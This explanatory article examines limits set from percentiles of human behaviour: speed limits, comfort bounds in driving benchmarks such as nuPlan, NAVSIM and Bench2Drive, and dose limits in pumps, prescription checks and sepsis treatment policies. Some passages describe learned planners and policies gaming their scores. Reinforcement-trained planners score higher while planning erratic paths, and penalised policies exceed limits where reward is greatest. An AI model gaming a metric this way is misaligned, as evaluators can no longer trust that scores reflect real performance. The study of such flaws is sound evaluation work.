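Nobody derived the figure of 85 from crash data. Part of its appeal had little to do with safety, since a limit that most drivers already obey is easier to enforce and does not turn reasonable people into lawbreakers. Grembek and colleagues found that over the next two decades, engineers increasingly described the 85th percentile as the safe speed and left out the check against accidents.

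The best-known evidence for the rule came later, in a 1964 study of crashes on rural highways by David Solomon, a government researcher. Vehicles traveling much slower or much faster than average crashed more often, so a plot of crash rate against speed formed a U. Supporters took this to mean that the 85th percentile was near the upper end of the safest range of speeds.

In 2017 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed this evidence and found it weak. The early studies measured speeds and crashes in different periods and relied on drivers' own reports of how fast they had been going. They also counted turning vehicles, which are slow because they are turning and may be hit for the same reason. When later researchers left these out, only drivers going well above the speed of traffic still crashed unusually often. The board found no strong evidence that the 85th percentile speed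 has the lowest crash rate on all types of road.

More recent research suggests there may be no safest percentile. Grembek and colleagues cite a formula from a 2012 federal guide in which the number of fatal crashes is proportional to average speed raised to the power 3.6, so a 5% rise in average speed means about 19% more fatal crashes. If slower traffic is always safer, setting a speed limit means trading off crashes against travel time, and a percentile of current speeds cannot determine the right balance.

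#### How the limit moves its own percentile

A speed limit also changes the behavior that engineers measure. According to the NTSB, when Utah raised the limit on some rural interstates from 75 to 80 mph, cars sped up by an average of 3.1 mph on those roads and 2.6 mph at three nearby locations where the limit stayed at 75. The next survey on either set of roads would therefore show a higher 85th percentile speed, which would support a higher limit under the rule.

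How far the limit rises depends on how much drivers speed up in response to each increase. Let g be the initial gap between the 85th percentile and the limit, and let k be the amount by which the 85th percentile rises for each 1 mph added to the limit. After engineers raise the limit by g, the gap is kg, then k²g after the next increase, and so on. If they keep raising the limit to close each new gap, it rises by g/(1 − k) in total. If the 85th percentile in Utah rose as much as the average speed, k was 3.1/5, or 0.62, and an initial gap of 5 mph would eventually raise the limit by about 13 mph. If drivers always keep the same margin above the limit, k is 1 and the limit rises forever. If they ignore the signs, k is 0 and the first increase closes the gap.

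Speeds on rural interstates in Montana rose by 10 to 15 mph over about two decades. Grembek and colleagues consider the feedback loop a plausible explanation, but speeds also rose in periods when the law did not change, so the loop cannot be the only cause. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that each 5 mph added to a state's maximum limit raises the chance of fatalities by 8.5% on interstates and 2.8% on other roads (reported in McMurray, 2025, *Today’s speed limits grew out of studies on rural roads*).

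Defenders of the rule believe k is close to zero. Jay Beeber of the National Motorists Association, a drivers' group, told McMurray that drivers respond to the design of the road and that the number on the sign hardly matters. When Boston cut its default limit from 30 to 25 mph in 2017, neither the average speed nor the 85th percentile changed meaningfully, which gives him some support. But the odds of a car exceeding 35 mph fell by 29%, so the change did affect the fastest drivers. The Utah result is harder to reconcile with Beeber's view. Drivers may respond more to a limit on an open highway, where little else slows them, than on a city street.

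Beeber also argues that a limit set too low widens the gap in speed between drivers who obey it and those who don't. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Speed Limit Fact Sheet*, engineers don't need to consider other factors because drivers' choice of speed already reflects them. That is plausible for a sharp bend, which drivers can see and which endangers them, but much less plausible for the risk to pedestrians. Drivers also underestimate their own speed, by about 10% at 70 mph and by up to 30% at 35 mph. And the 85th percentile can be well above the speed that drivers consider acceptable. In a 2015 survey that the NTSB cites, 89% of drivers considered it unacceptable to exceed the limit by 10 mph on a residential street, but 45% had done so in the past month.

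#### The rule since 2023

The federal manual on traffic signs used to recommend posting a speed limit within 5 mph of the 85th percentile. A new edition in December 2023 made the percentile one of several factors. As quoted by NACTO (2024), an association of city transportation officials, it tells engineers working on urban and suburban arterials or rural main streets not to rely on the percentile without considering the other factors. To address the feedback loop, it says engineers should consider redesigning the road or enforcing the existing limit if past studies show the 85th percentile rising consistently. Some campaigners doubt this will change much. In Streetsblog's *Feds, Advocates Talk About What’s In The New MUTCD (And What Isn’t)!*, Beth Osborne of Transportation for America says that officials treat the manual as protection against lawsuits.

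Practice has changed unevenly. *Review of Current Practices for Setting Posted Speed Limits* (Kim, Kelley-Baker and Chen, 2019) reports a 2018 survey of 175 traffic engineers, 98% of whom considered the 85th percentile when changing a limit. Some said the law kept them from giving other factors enough weight. In 2025, officials in Sylvania Township, Ohio, asked for the 55 mph limit on a road that passes two schools and a busy park to be reviewed, hoping to lower it to 40 mph or less. The county's engineers found that the limit under the rule would be 60, and it stayed at 55 only because that is the state maximum for that type of road. Yet Ohio lets cities use the 50th percentile where many people walk or cycle, and California now allows local governments to depart from the rule if they can show a safety need.

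TxDOT's *Guidelines for Selecting Speed Limits*, the Texas manual, still uses the 85th percentile as the basis for limits on all roads. ITE, the engineers' professional body, has moved further away from that approach. Its page *Setting Speed Limits*, which cites a December 2025 revision of the federal manual, advises treating speeds above the target as a reason to review the road, not as an automatic reason to raise the limit.

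Many authorities never followed the rule as strictly as their manuals suggest. NCHRP found in 875 speed studies on city streets that the 85th percentile speed was about 4 mph above the posted limit, while the average speed was roughly equal to the limit. The limits on those streets were close to the median speed, whatever percentile the engineers had consulted.

A similar loop can develop with an AI system if designers recompute the percentile from records that include the system's own behavior. Suppose a tenth of all recorded braking comes from automated cars that always brake 0.2 m/s² harder than the human 99th percentile. The 99th percentile of the combined records is then the level at which those cars brake, so the next cut-off will be 0.2 m/s² higher. Designers can avoid this by using only human records, although people may in time adapt to the automated cars around them. The loop also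 cannot start if the cars never exceed the cut-off, and whether they exceed it depends on the penalty.

### What the penalty has to do

With a penalty of λ · max(0, b − c) for braking b above the cut-off c, a system gains by exceeding the soft limit whenever the extra braking adds more reward than the penalty subtracts. For example, if the cut-off is 4.41 m/s² and λ = 2, braking at 6 m/s² exceeds the cut-off by 1.59 m/s² and incurs a penalty of 3.2 points. If the reward function deducts 100 points for a crash, the system gains by braking this hard when doing so lowers the probability of a crash by more than 3.2 percentage points. The table shows how this threshold changes with λ, assuming that the penalty applies once per maneuver.

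| λ (points per m/s²) | Cost of braking at 6 m/s² | Reduction in crash probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 points | More than 0.8 percentage points |
| 2 | 3.2 points | More than 3.2 percentage points |
| 20 | 31.8 points | More than 31.8 percentage points |
| 70 | 111.3 points | None, even if a crash is otherwise certain |

Choosing λ therefore means deciding how much discomfort a given reduction in danger is worth. A value that looks moderate may be far too high or too low. If the software applies the penalty every tenth of a second, a two-second stop adds up to twenty times the penalty shown in the table. A designer who copies λ from another project without checking its time step and reward scale may get a very different limit.

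The penalty is also the same whatever the reason for braking. If driving fast up to a junction and stopping late earns 4 points for saved time, a car with λ = 2 will do that too. Raising λ to 20 stops the late braking, but it also stops the car from braking hard when that would cut the risk of a crash by 25 percentage points. No single value of λ allows all useful hard braking while preventing hard braking done to save time. Doing both requires a cut-off that depends on the situation, or a smaller reward for saved time.

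The shape of the penalty also affects how far the car exceeds the cut-off. Suppose each additional m/s² of braking earns the car 3 points. Under the linear penalty with λ = 2, the car brakes harder for as long as those gains continue, while with λ = 4 it brakes only up to the cut-off. Under a quadratic penalty, λ(b − c)², with λ = 2, the car exceeds the cut-off by 0.75 m/s², because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the reward. The quadratic penalty is very small for slight excesses, so the car will usually exceed the cut-off a little, but the penalty rises quickly for larger ones.

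#### Adjusting λ during training

Instead of guessing λ, designers can choose how often the system may exceed the cut-off and let the training process find the penalty. After each round, the software updates λ to

max(0, λ + η(v − d)),

where v is the share of actions beyond the cut-off, d is the target share and η sets the size of the adjustment. If the target is 1%, the policy exceeds the cut-off 4% of the time and η is 10, then λ rises by 0.3. It keeps rising until the rate reaches the target, and falls if the rate drops below it. For a cut-off at the human 99th percentile, 1% is a natural target, because people exceed it that often.

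This method saves the designer from having to work out how large the penalty for a hard stop should be, but it controls only how often hard stops happen on average. People tend to brake hardest in emergencies. A policy with the same 1% allowance will brake that hard wherever doing so earns the most reward, which may be at empty junctions. Comparing only the overall rates would make the policy's braking look as human as theirs.

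A badly chosen target can also ruin training. Ho and colleagues, who penalized game-playing agents for shaking and spinning, point out that an agent may need some strange behavior to play well, and that researchers can rarely tell how much without experiments. If researchers allow too little, learning may stall. Ho and colleagues therefore reversed the problem by minimizing strange behavior on the condition that the agent still earns enough reward. They suggest requiring 80% of the reward an unrestricted agent earns. They multiply the penalty by a weight that stays near zero while the agent's average score is far below this threshold and rises along an S-shaped curve as the score approaches and passes it. The agents learned to play first and to move normally afterwards. They performed as well as unrestricted agents with far less shaking and spinning, though they still spun slightly more than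 human players.

That order of priorities is reasonable for a game, where odd movements are merely unpleasant to watch. It would be a poor choice for drug doses, because the system would exceed the limit whenever it could not otherwise perform well enough.

#### When to use a hard limit

A hard limit does not let the system trade a violation for more reward, so a mistake in the reward function cannot weaken the limit, and an inspector can check compliance without knowing what the system was trained to maximize. But the cut-off has to be right, because the car cannot exceed it even to avoid a certain crash. Sampling error in the cut-off also does more damage than under a soft limit, which still lets the system exceed a cut-off that is slightly too low when the stakes are high.

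Designers can combine a soft limit, set where behavior becomes unusual, with a hard limit, set where no situation would justify going further. A percentile can help place the soft limit because it measures how unusual an action is, but placing the hard limit requires evidence about harm. Braking as hard as the tires allow may sometimes be justified, but many drugs have a dose that no patient should receive, however often clinicians have prescribed it.

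## Driving: limits on acceleration, braking and steering

The most widely copied limits based on human driving come from nuPlan, a benchmark in which software drives a simulated car through scenes recorded in real traffic. Other benchmarks have adopted its comfort limits, and developers now train planners on scores that include them. A flaw in the limits can therefore affect how planners drive as well as how researchers rank them.

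### The nuPlan comfort check

nuPlan gives a planner control of one car for up to 15 seconds and then checks six quantities. Besides acceleration along the road and sideways, it measures yaw rate (how fast the car rotates as it turns), yaw acceleration, jerk along the road and total jerk. The table gives the bounds from the documentation of nuPlan (2023), with an equivalent calculated from each.

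| Quantity | Bound | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration along the road | −4.05 to 2.40 m/s² | Reaching 100 km/h from rest in about 12 seconds |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² | Taking a bend of 39 metres' radius at 50 km/h |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s | Turning 54 degrees in a second |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² | Reaching the maximum yaw rate in half a second |
| Jerk along the road | 4.13 m/s³ | Taking about a second to reach the maximum braking |
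| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ | About twice the bound along the road |

The developers chose these values by examining recordings of expert drivers, but they state no percentile. Other records give a rough idea of how strict the bounds are. The braking bound of 4.05 m/s² would be just below the 99th percentile in the cut-in data and close to the 99.9th on the curve fitted to the Shanghai drivers, whose readings include a lot of routine braking.

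The experts were probably the drivers who recorded nuPlan's own dataset. According to *Towards learning-based planning*, they drove a fleet of 31 vehicles for 1,282 hours in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and were told to drive naturally and safely. The dataset leaves out heavy rain and night driving, which would have made it harder to track other road users accurately. Drivers who know they are being recorded and have been told to drive safely probably brake hard less often than the public. If so, the bounds are stricter than the same percentiles of ordinary driving would be.

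A single reading outside any of the bounds sets the comfort score C for the scene to 0. Otherwise C is 1. The score for the whole scene is

G · (5T + 5P + 4S + 2C) / 16,

where T is 1 if the car never came too close to a collision, P is its progress compared with the human driver's, and S falls with speeding. G combines the most serious checks. It is 0 if, for example, the car hits a pedestrian, leaves the road or makes less than a fifth of the human driver's progress.

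Comfort is therefore a soft limit that makes up an eighth of the score. A planner with an otherwise perfect score gains by breaking a comfort bound if doing so removes a crash risk of more than one in eight. The team that won nuPlan's 2023 competition had the lowest comfort score of the top four, 0.919, in the test where other traffic does not react to the car. Failing the comfort check in 8% of scenes lowered the team's overall score by only about 0.01, and it still scored 0.928 on that test, ahead of the next team's 0.890.

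### How other benchmarks adopted the bounds

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists the same numbers for NAVSIM, a benchmark in which a planner submits a four-second path for a recorded scene. NAVSIM simulates a car whose controller, the software that operates the steering and pedals, tries to follow the path. It then checks how the car moves, not the path itself. Comfort counts for a sixth of the weighted part of the score, with a weight of 2 against 5 for progress and 5 for time to collision.

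Bench2Drive applies the bounds to 220 routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. Each route puts the car in a difficult situation. The routes are much longer than nuPlan's scenes, so almost every planner would break a bound somewhere. Bench2Drive therefore splits each route into one-second segments and reports the share that stay within all the bounds.

*Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps nuPlan's check but raises its bounds. It tests planners on 1,182 scenes, most of them from German cities with many pedestrians and cyclists. To suit these conditions, it raises the braking bound from 4.05 to 6.0 m/s², the acceleration bound from 2.40 to 4.0 m/s² and the bound on jerk along the road from 4.13 to 6.0 m/s³. A stop at 5 m/s², which is a violation in the original nuPlan, is therefore acceptable in this version.

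### A comfort score for standing still

In *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues ran eight driving systems on all of Bench2Drive's routes. Across the eight systems, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time the car stood still. Their October 2026 audit found errors in the code and a more basic flaw that fixing the code would not remove.

The errors arose when Bench2Drive's developers adapted nuPlan's check to a different simulator. CARLA records the car's motion 20 times a second, but Bench2Drive's code calculates jerk as if it did so 10 times a second, so the result is off by a factor of two. nuPlan smooths acceleration over 0.8 seconds and calculates jerk over 1.5 seconds, whereas Bench2Drive uses a window of seven readings, or 0.35 seconds. Brief spikes that nuPlan would average out can therefore count as violations. Bench2Drive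 also smooths each one-second segment separately, which distorts the values at both ends.

The error in units is even larger. CARLA reports yaw rate in degrees per second, and Bench2Drive's code compares it with nuPlan's bound of 0.95 radians per second without converting it. A car therefore fails if it turns faster than about one degree per second, and at that rate a right-angle turn takes a minute and a half. The code also compares the yaw rate with the bound for yaw acceleration. A cut-off taken from human records is valid only if the system's behavior is measured the same way as the drivers' was, and Bench2Drive uses nuPlan's bounds but measures behavior differently.

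The basic flaw is that all of the bounds limit how much the car moves, so a car that does nothing satisfies them all. Bench2Drive's segments are units of time, so a car stuck behind an obstacle is credited with another comfortable segment every second. After Aghajanzadeh and colleagues fixed the code, the correlation between the comfort score and standing still was 0.66. They then divided each route into 100 stretches of equal length, so that a stationary car gets no credit, and the correlation fell to 0.06. The table shows all three versions of the comfort score, each out of 100.

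| System | Time standing still | Original comfort | With code fixed | Scored by distance | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 48% | 46 | 57 | 37 | 46 |
| UniAD | 46% | 39 | 79 | 73 | 38 |
| SimLingo | 32% | 32 | 37 | 26 | 88 |
| CaRL | 25% | 23 | 61 | 72 | 82 |
| Orion | 23% | 15 | 70 | 76 | 75 |
| PDM-Lite | 20% | 23 | 33 | 36 | 97 |
| TFv6 | 20% | 20 | 26 | 29 | 94 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 7% | 8 | 24 | 50 | 87 |

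With the corrections, VAD falls from first place to fifth, and Orion rises from seventh to first. The new score's designers acknowledge that they built it to remove the correlation, so the drop to 0.06 does not prove that the score measures comfort. A better sign is that systems that drove faster relative to surrounding traffic had lower comfort scores (correlation −0.69), as one would expect. With only eight systems, this is suggestive at best.

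nuPlan itself gives little reward for standing still, because a car that makes less than a fifth of the human driver's progress scores zero for the scene. Bench2Drive reports comfort as a separate figure, without that safeguard. Scoring by distance restores part of it, but a car that crawls along the whole route can still satisfy every bound. UniAD has the lowest driving score of the eight and still ranks second for comfort by distance. To catch excessive caution, a designer needs a lower limit on speed or progress as well.

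### Hard braking in emergencies

Bench2Drive's routes are full of emergencies, so bounds taken from ordinary driving can penalize the right response, as *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* argues. The bounds lengthen an emergency stop. From 50 km/h, a car braking at the 4.05 m/s² limit needs about 24 metres to stop, ten more than if it braked as hard as a dry road allows. Applied strictly, the jerk bound adds almost 7 metres more, because the car must take a second to reach 4.05 m/s².

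Much of the −0.73 correlation between comfort and driving quality across twenty methods probably comes from cars standing still, so it is weak support for this argument. The method with the highest comfort score, 51.5, had a driving score of only 30.5. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.73 among their eight systems, but it weakened to −0.42 when they scored comfort by distance. No clear relationship remained after they adjusted for speed, though eight systems are too few to rule out a modest one.

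The argument still holds for individual maneuvers. Scoring by distance may even increase the penalty for an emergency stop. On a 150-metre route, a 15-metre stop covers a tenth of the stretches but only two or three of the original one-second segments.

### Optimization inside the bounds

Once a planner is within the bounds, driving more smoothly does not improve its comfort score. Zhu and colleagues studied the effects of training planners on NAVSIM's score. In 291,504 evaluations, planners failed the comfort check 410 times, or 0.14%. On a set of difficult scenes, the quantity that came closest to its bound reached about a third of it on average, both for the planners they examined and for the human drivers. Planners cannot fail one of the six checks, because NAVSIM's model of the car always gives the sideways acceleration as zero.

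They also compared planners before and after reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive, which has 2-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions, first learned to imitate human drivers and was then trained on NAVSIM's score. Both versions scored higher after the second stage, but their planned paths became more erratic. In the table, heading jitter adds up how much the path's rate of turning changes from one half-second to the next, and peak acceleration includes braking.

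| Measure | 2B before | 2B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM score (0 to 1) | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.869 | 0.903 |
| Heading jitter (radians) | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| Peak acceleration in the plan (m/s²) | 1.14 | 2.84 | 1.14 | 2.95 |
| Peak acceleration of the simulated car (m/s²) | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 1.34 |

The recorded human drivers' paths, measured the same way as the plans, had an average peak acceleration of 0.97 m/s². After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive's plans required about three times as much. The simulated car still stayed well within the comfort bounds because its controller did not follow the plans exactly.

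Erratic planning hardly affects NAVSIM's score. When Zhu and colleagues smoothed the paths of another planner, DiffusionDrive v2, they removed 70% to 74% of its heading jitter, and its average score changed by less than 0.01. DiffusionDrive v2 generates 800 candidate paths for each scene and chooses one. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several candidates tied for the highest score despite differing in jitter, so the score could not be used to pick the smoothest of them.

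An erratic plan might not matter if the car's controller always smooths it out. To test this, the researchers ran planners through 288 scenes, with each planner making a new plan every half-second. When a controller followed the plans, reinforcement learning raised the smaller ReCogDrive's score by 0.218. When the simulator moved the car exactly along each plan, reinforcement learning lowered the score by 0.236. The larger version gained 0.158 with the controller and lost 0.200 without it. ReCogDrive's improvement therefore depended on how its plans were carried out, though the losses don't predict how it would perform on a road, because no real car follows a plan exactly.

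NAVSIM-v2, a newer version of the benchmark, detects the problem with an "extended comfort" check. The check compares the motion resulting from two successive plans and fails the planner if the two motions differ too much, for example by more than 0.7 m/s² in acceleration. After reinforcement learning, the share of original scenes in which ReCogDrive passed fell from 76% to 33% for the smaller version and from 77% to 20% for the larger. Improvements elsewhere made up for the loss, so each version's overall score fell by only 0.008, which could be due to chance.

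Replacing the pass-or-fail comfort score with a graded one helps only a little. Zhu and colleagues tried a version that falls steadily as the car approaches a bound. With this score, DiffusionDrive v2 kept 65% to 75% of its lead over its predecessor, which learned by imitation and planned much smoother paths. The graded score still measured the car's motion after the controller had acted on the plan.

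Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. Zhu and colleagues tested five planners on NAVSIM both before and after it, and heading jitter rose in four of them, though only slightly in Qwen-Drive. In the fifth, NoRD, jitter fell from 0.99 to 0.78 radians while the score rose from 0.738 to 0.846. NoRD can choose only from a fixed list of paths taken from human driving, which may have kept its plans smooth. It also started with the lowest score and the highest jitter of the five, so it had the most room to improve on both. Heading jitter also fell in Plan-R1, which the researchers tested on nuPlan, but the simulated car's peak jerk along the road rose by 0.14 to 0.21 m/s³.

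### Building the limits into the available actions

NAVSIM and Bench2Drive check comfort after the car has moved. Rothenhäusler and colleagues instead prevented their simulated cars from choosing uncomfortable actions. Ten times a second, the policy picks one of seven accelerations and one of thirteen steering rates. Before each choice, the software calculates which combinations would keep the car's acceleration and jerk within the limits, given its speed and recent motion.

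The permitted range of steering rates shrinks quickly as speed increases, because the sideways jerk from a given steering rate grows roughly with the square of the speed. If the thirteen steering rates evenly cover the range permitted at 5 m/s on a straight road, then at 20 m/s the range is sixteen times narrower and includes only the middle option, keeping the wheel still. The simplest remedy, replacing each forbidden steering rate with the nearest permitted one, would reduce the other twelve options to two actions, steering left or right as fast as the limit allows, and the policy would lose fine control. Rothenhäusler and colleagues avoid this by spreading the thirteen options across the range permitted at each step.

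They tested two sets of limits from earlier research. They place the looser "aggressive" limits at the extremes of human driving, while the tighter "normal" limits are based on what seated passengers find acceptable. Both sets nearly eliminated violations. The share of cars that reached their goal fell from 98.7% without limits to 96.9% under the aggressive limits and 92.7% under the normal ones. The share that collided rose from 0.48% to 1.65% and 2.27%, respectively. Spreading out the options worked slightly better than replacing the forbidden ones on most measures, but it led to slightly more collisions under the normal limits (2.27% against 2.12%).

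The increase from 1.65% to 2.27% comes from forbidding braking and steering that some people do use, since the aggressive limits already exclude maneuvers that no human driver would attempt. This suggests that a hard limit on comfort should be closer to the extremes of human driving than to its normal range.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues did not train a policy with a penalty for comparison, so their results show how much worse performance is with a hard limit than with no limit. A well-chosen penalty might have prevented most of the violations with fewer collisions than the hard limit.

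### What the bounds detect

Comfort bounds are good at detecting motion that people almost never produce, and anyone with a log of the car's movements can check them. Their usefulness depends on the planner. Rothenhäusler and colleagues trained some cars without such limits, by trial and error and with direct control of acceleration and steering, and a comfort check immediately detects those cars' last-second swerves. In NAVSIM, where many planners first learn from human drivers and a controller carries out their plans, almost every planner passes almost every time, so the check does little to show which one drives best.

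The bounds, like any cap on braking force, apply equally to an emergency stop for a child and a late stop at a red light. The planner in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* instead limits the speed at which the car approaches a red light, which leaves the car free to brake hard for the child. To stop within distance d from speed v, a car has to brake at v²/(2d). The planner learns to give a speed a full score if this deceleration is at most 2.5 m/s² and zero if it is 4 m/s² or more. A speed of 10 m/s therefore gets a full score 20 metres from a stop line and zero at 12.5 metres.

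The developers chose 2.5 and 4 m/s² themselves, but a designer could take both numbers from records of how people approach stop lines. The designer would then measure how hard a driver's speed requires them to brake. This measure separates late braking from emergency braking, which a cap on braking force cannot do.

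## Drug dosing: limits drawn from what clinicians prescribe

Whether a dose is too high depends on the patient. Forty milligrams of furosemide, a drug that makes the kidneys shed water, is an ordinary daily dose for an adult. In 2019, a doctor at a Japanese university hospital prescribed it for a baby weighing 460 grams, which was more than 14 times the maximum for that baby. A pharmacist noticed in time. In *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues (2021) collected this error and 30 others and tested whether software could catch them by learning what doctors normally prescribe. Many hospitals also rely on limits set by experts, for example in the pumps that deliver drugs into a vein.

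### Infusion pumps

A smart infusion pump checks the dose a nurse enters against a drug library, a list of minimum and maximum doses for each drug. If the dose crosses a soft limit, the pump shows an alert, which the nurse can override. If the dose crosses a hard limit, the nurse has to cancel and start again.

*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) is a study of pump records from 2014 to 2016 in a neonatal intensive care unit in Cincinnati. Neonatologists, pharmacists and nurse practitioners compiled the unit's library of 158 drugs, and a team reviewed the limits every month. About 60% of the drugs and fluids had a hard maximum. The limits were therefore based on expert judgment, not on a percentile of past orders.

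In the pump records, nurses started about 322,000 infusions with the library switched on, and about 3.2% of those starts set off a soft-maximum alert. On average, the soft maximum was therefore near the 97th percentile of entered doses, and by the same calculation the hard maximum was near the 99.95th. These percentiles are rough because they combine many drugs and because one infusion can set off several alerts.

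| Limit crossed | Alerts | Nurse overrode the alert | Nurse canceled or changed the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft minimum | 5,358 | 3,500 (65%) | 1,858 |
| Soft maximum | 10,168 | 8,075 (79%) | 2,093 |
| Hard minimum | 34 | Not possible | 34 |
| Hard maximum | 160 | Not possible | 160 |
| All | 15,720 | 11,575 (74%) | 4,145 |

The 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum are the best evidence that the limits prevented harm, since some of the doses were 7 to 29 times the maximum. Melton and colleagues reviewed 20 of these attempts and judged 15 to be true discrepancies. The other five probably came from nurses who ran the pump fast to fill the tubing before treatment. If the 20 cases were typical, about 120 of the 160 were real errors, but the sample is so small that the number could plausibly be between 80 and 145.

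The soft limits are harder to judge, because an override may mean that the nurse ignored a real warning or that the baby needed an unusual dose. Many of the doses were only 20% to 50% above the soft maximum. Alerts also came in clusters. In one month, a single patient accounted for three quarters of them, including all 415 for the opioid hydromorphone. A baby who needs more than the usual dose can set off an alert every time a nurse restarts the pump. A hospital could reduce these repeats by having the pump compare each dose with the last one a clinician confirmed for the same patient and warn of a sudden change instead of a steady high dose.

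Nurses also ran about 13% of infusions in a basic mode that bypasses the library and all its dose limits. They told the researchers that the library lacked many of the intravenous fluids they used. Even a hard limit protects only the patients whose infusions use the library, and people are more likely to bypass a library that has too few options.

### Learning the limits from past prescriptions

Experts can set a maximum only if they know what it should be, and drug labels often give no dose for children. Nagata and colleagues therefore used a one-class support vector machine, a method that draws a boundary around most of the data without needing examples of errors. They built a separate model for each of 21 drugs, using between about 2,000 and 54,000 prescriptions per drug. Each prescription is a point x with three coordinates: the patient's age, weight and daily dose. The model computes

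f(x) = Σ αᵢ · exp(−γ‖xᵢ − x‖²) − ρ,

where the xᵢ are past prescriptions, the weights αᵢ and the threshold ρ come from training, and γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. If f(x) is negative, too few past prescriptions resemble the new one, and the software flags it.

Another setting, ν, caps the share of training prescriptions that may fall outside the boundary. The researchers set it at 1% because known dosing errors made up between 0.01% and 0.44% of prescriptions, depending on the drug. The resulting percentile envelope covers age, weight and dose together, so 40 mg of furosemide can be normal for an adult and abnormal for a baby.

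The models flagged 27 of the 31 errors. They missed two prescriptions of a cough medicine for babies, a dose of the painkiller celecoxib a third above the maximum, and a dose of furosemide for a 13-year-old that was a fiftieth of the minimum. But all 31 doses were outside the range given on the drug's label or in a standard medical reference, and the study included only drugs for which such a range existed. A check against the published range would have caught every error. The learned boundary would be most useful where no range exists, but the study didn't test it there. Pharmacists had already caught all 31 errors, so the result provides little evidence about errors that people overlook.

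To measure false alarms, Nagata and colleagues made test sets in which half the prescriptions were normal and half were artificial errors, at twice the maximum dose or a tenth of the minimum. The models caught 96.4% of the overdoses, and 98.6% of their overdose flags were correct. These figures imply that the models flagged about 1.4% of the normal prescriptions, close to the 1% allowed in training.

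Most of the flags would be false in a hospital, where far fewer than half of prescriptions are errors. If one prescription in 1,000 were an overdose, only 6% or 7% of flags would be correct. Even at 0.44%, the highest error rate among the 21 drugs, about three flags in four would be false. The true share of false flags could be higher, because every normal prescription in the test sets was within the published range, and doctors sometimes have good reasons to go outside it.

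Underdoses were harder to detect. The models detected 79% of the artificial ones, but only 18% for one antibiotic. The software's distance measure may explain this. Doubling a large dose moves it far from other prescriptions, but cutting a small dose to a tenth moves it by only a few milligrams. Using the logarithm of the dose would treat the two errors more evenly.

Nagata and colleagues report that MedAware, a commercial system, checked 78,017 prescriptions in live use and raised 282 alerts. Doctors stopped or changed the prescription after 135 of those alerts (48%), compared with 26% for the pumps in Cincinnati. The comparison is loose because the two systems check different things and MedAware's method is not public. Neither percentage measures how many errors the software missed.

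### Comparing doctors with their colleagues

Hospitals can also apply a statistical cut-off to a doctor's whole pattern of prescribing. *Design and Implementation of an Opioid Scorecard for Hospital System–Wide Peer Comparison* (Slovis, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a quarterly scorecard at Jefferson Health, a group of 18 hospitals around Philadelphia. The scorecard compares each prescriber with colleagues in the same specialty and division on five measures, such as the number of opioid prescriptions and the number lasting more than five days. The outlier threshold is 1.5 times the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

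In the usual form of this rule, the threshold is 1.5 interquartile ranges above the 75th percentile, and about 0.35% of a normal distribution lies above it. The scorecard flagged a much larger share of its 2,034 prescribers, with 188 (9%) outliers for the number of prescriptions and 386 (19%) outliers on at least one measure. Much of the difference probably arises because a few doctors in each specialty prescribe far more than the rest. The measures are counts that aren't adjusted for how many patients a doctor treats, so some of these doctors may simply see more patients in pain.

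The highest prescribers cannot raise their own threshold, because the interquartile range depends only on the middle half of the group. But if the middle half prescribes too much, the threshold rises too. Three of the five measures guard against this by counting only prescriptions that exceed a fixed duration or daily dose from the hospital group's guidelines.

Crossing the threshold has no automatic consequence. Doctors receive their own results by email, department heads see the names of the 15 highest prescribers, and chief medical officers receive a list of extreme outliers. Opioid prescribing fell by 1.6% a quarter after the scorecards began. Slovis and colleagues had no comparison group, so the decline could have had other causes.

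### How sepsis software inherits its limits

A learned dosing policy proposes the dose itself, unlike pump limits and scorecards, which check what people do. Researchers have often studied such policies for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best amounts for a given patient are uncertain.

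Many studies follow the setup of the AI Clinician, a system that Komorowski and colleagues introduced in 2018. Khakharova, Sakizloglou and Lambers (2025), in *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, applied a version of it to 18,573 patient records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays. The software divides each stay into four-hour steps and summarizes the patient's condition at each step in 38 measurements. It sorts fluid and vasopressor doses into five levels each, which gives 25 possible combinations, or actions. The policy earns +1 if the patient survives and −1 if not. It learns entirely from the records, a method known as offline reinforcement learning, because letting it experiment on patients would be unethical.

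The levels come from the doses clinicians gave. Khakharova and colleagues describe them as "five quartiles", which makes sense if one level means no drug and the other four are quartiles of the doses given. If those doses run evenly from 1 to 100 units, the top level covers 76 to 100. If the software then converts a level back into a dose by taking the middle of its range, it can recommend at most 88 units. Sorting doses into levels was meant to simplify the learning problem, but it therefore also caps recommendations at about the 88th percentile of the doses given.

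This limit is crude. The policy learns one value for the whole top level, so it treats doses of 76 and 100 the same. It can also choose any of the 25 actions for any patient, including the highest vasopressor level for someone with normal blood pressure.

Khakharova and colleagues used a form of batch-constrained Q-learning, which adds a limit that does depend on the patient's condition. The algorithm estimates how likely clinicians would be to take each action in that condition, then excludes any action less than 0.3 times as likely as the most common one. If clinicians would choose the most common action 40% of the time, the algorithm excludes any action they would choose less than 12% of the time. This cut-off is based on human behavior but is not a percentile, and the share of clinicians' choices it excludes varies from patient to patient.

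### Why records cannot show what rare doses do

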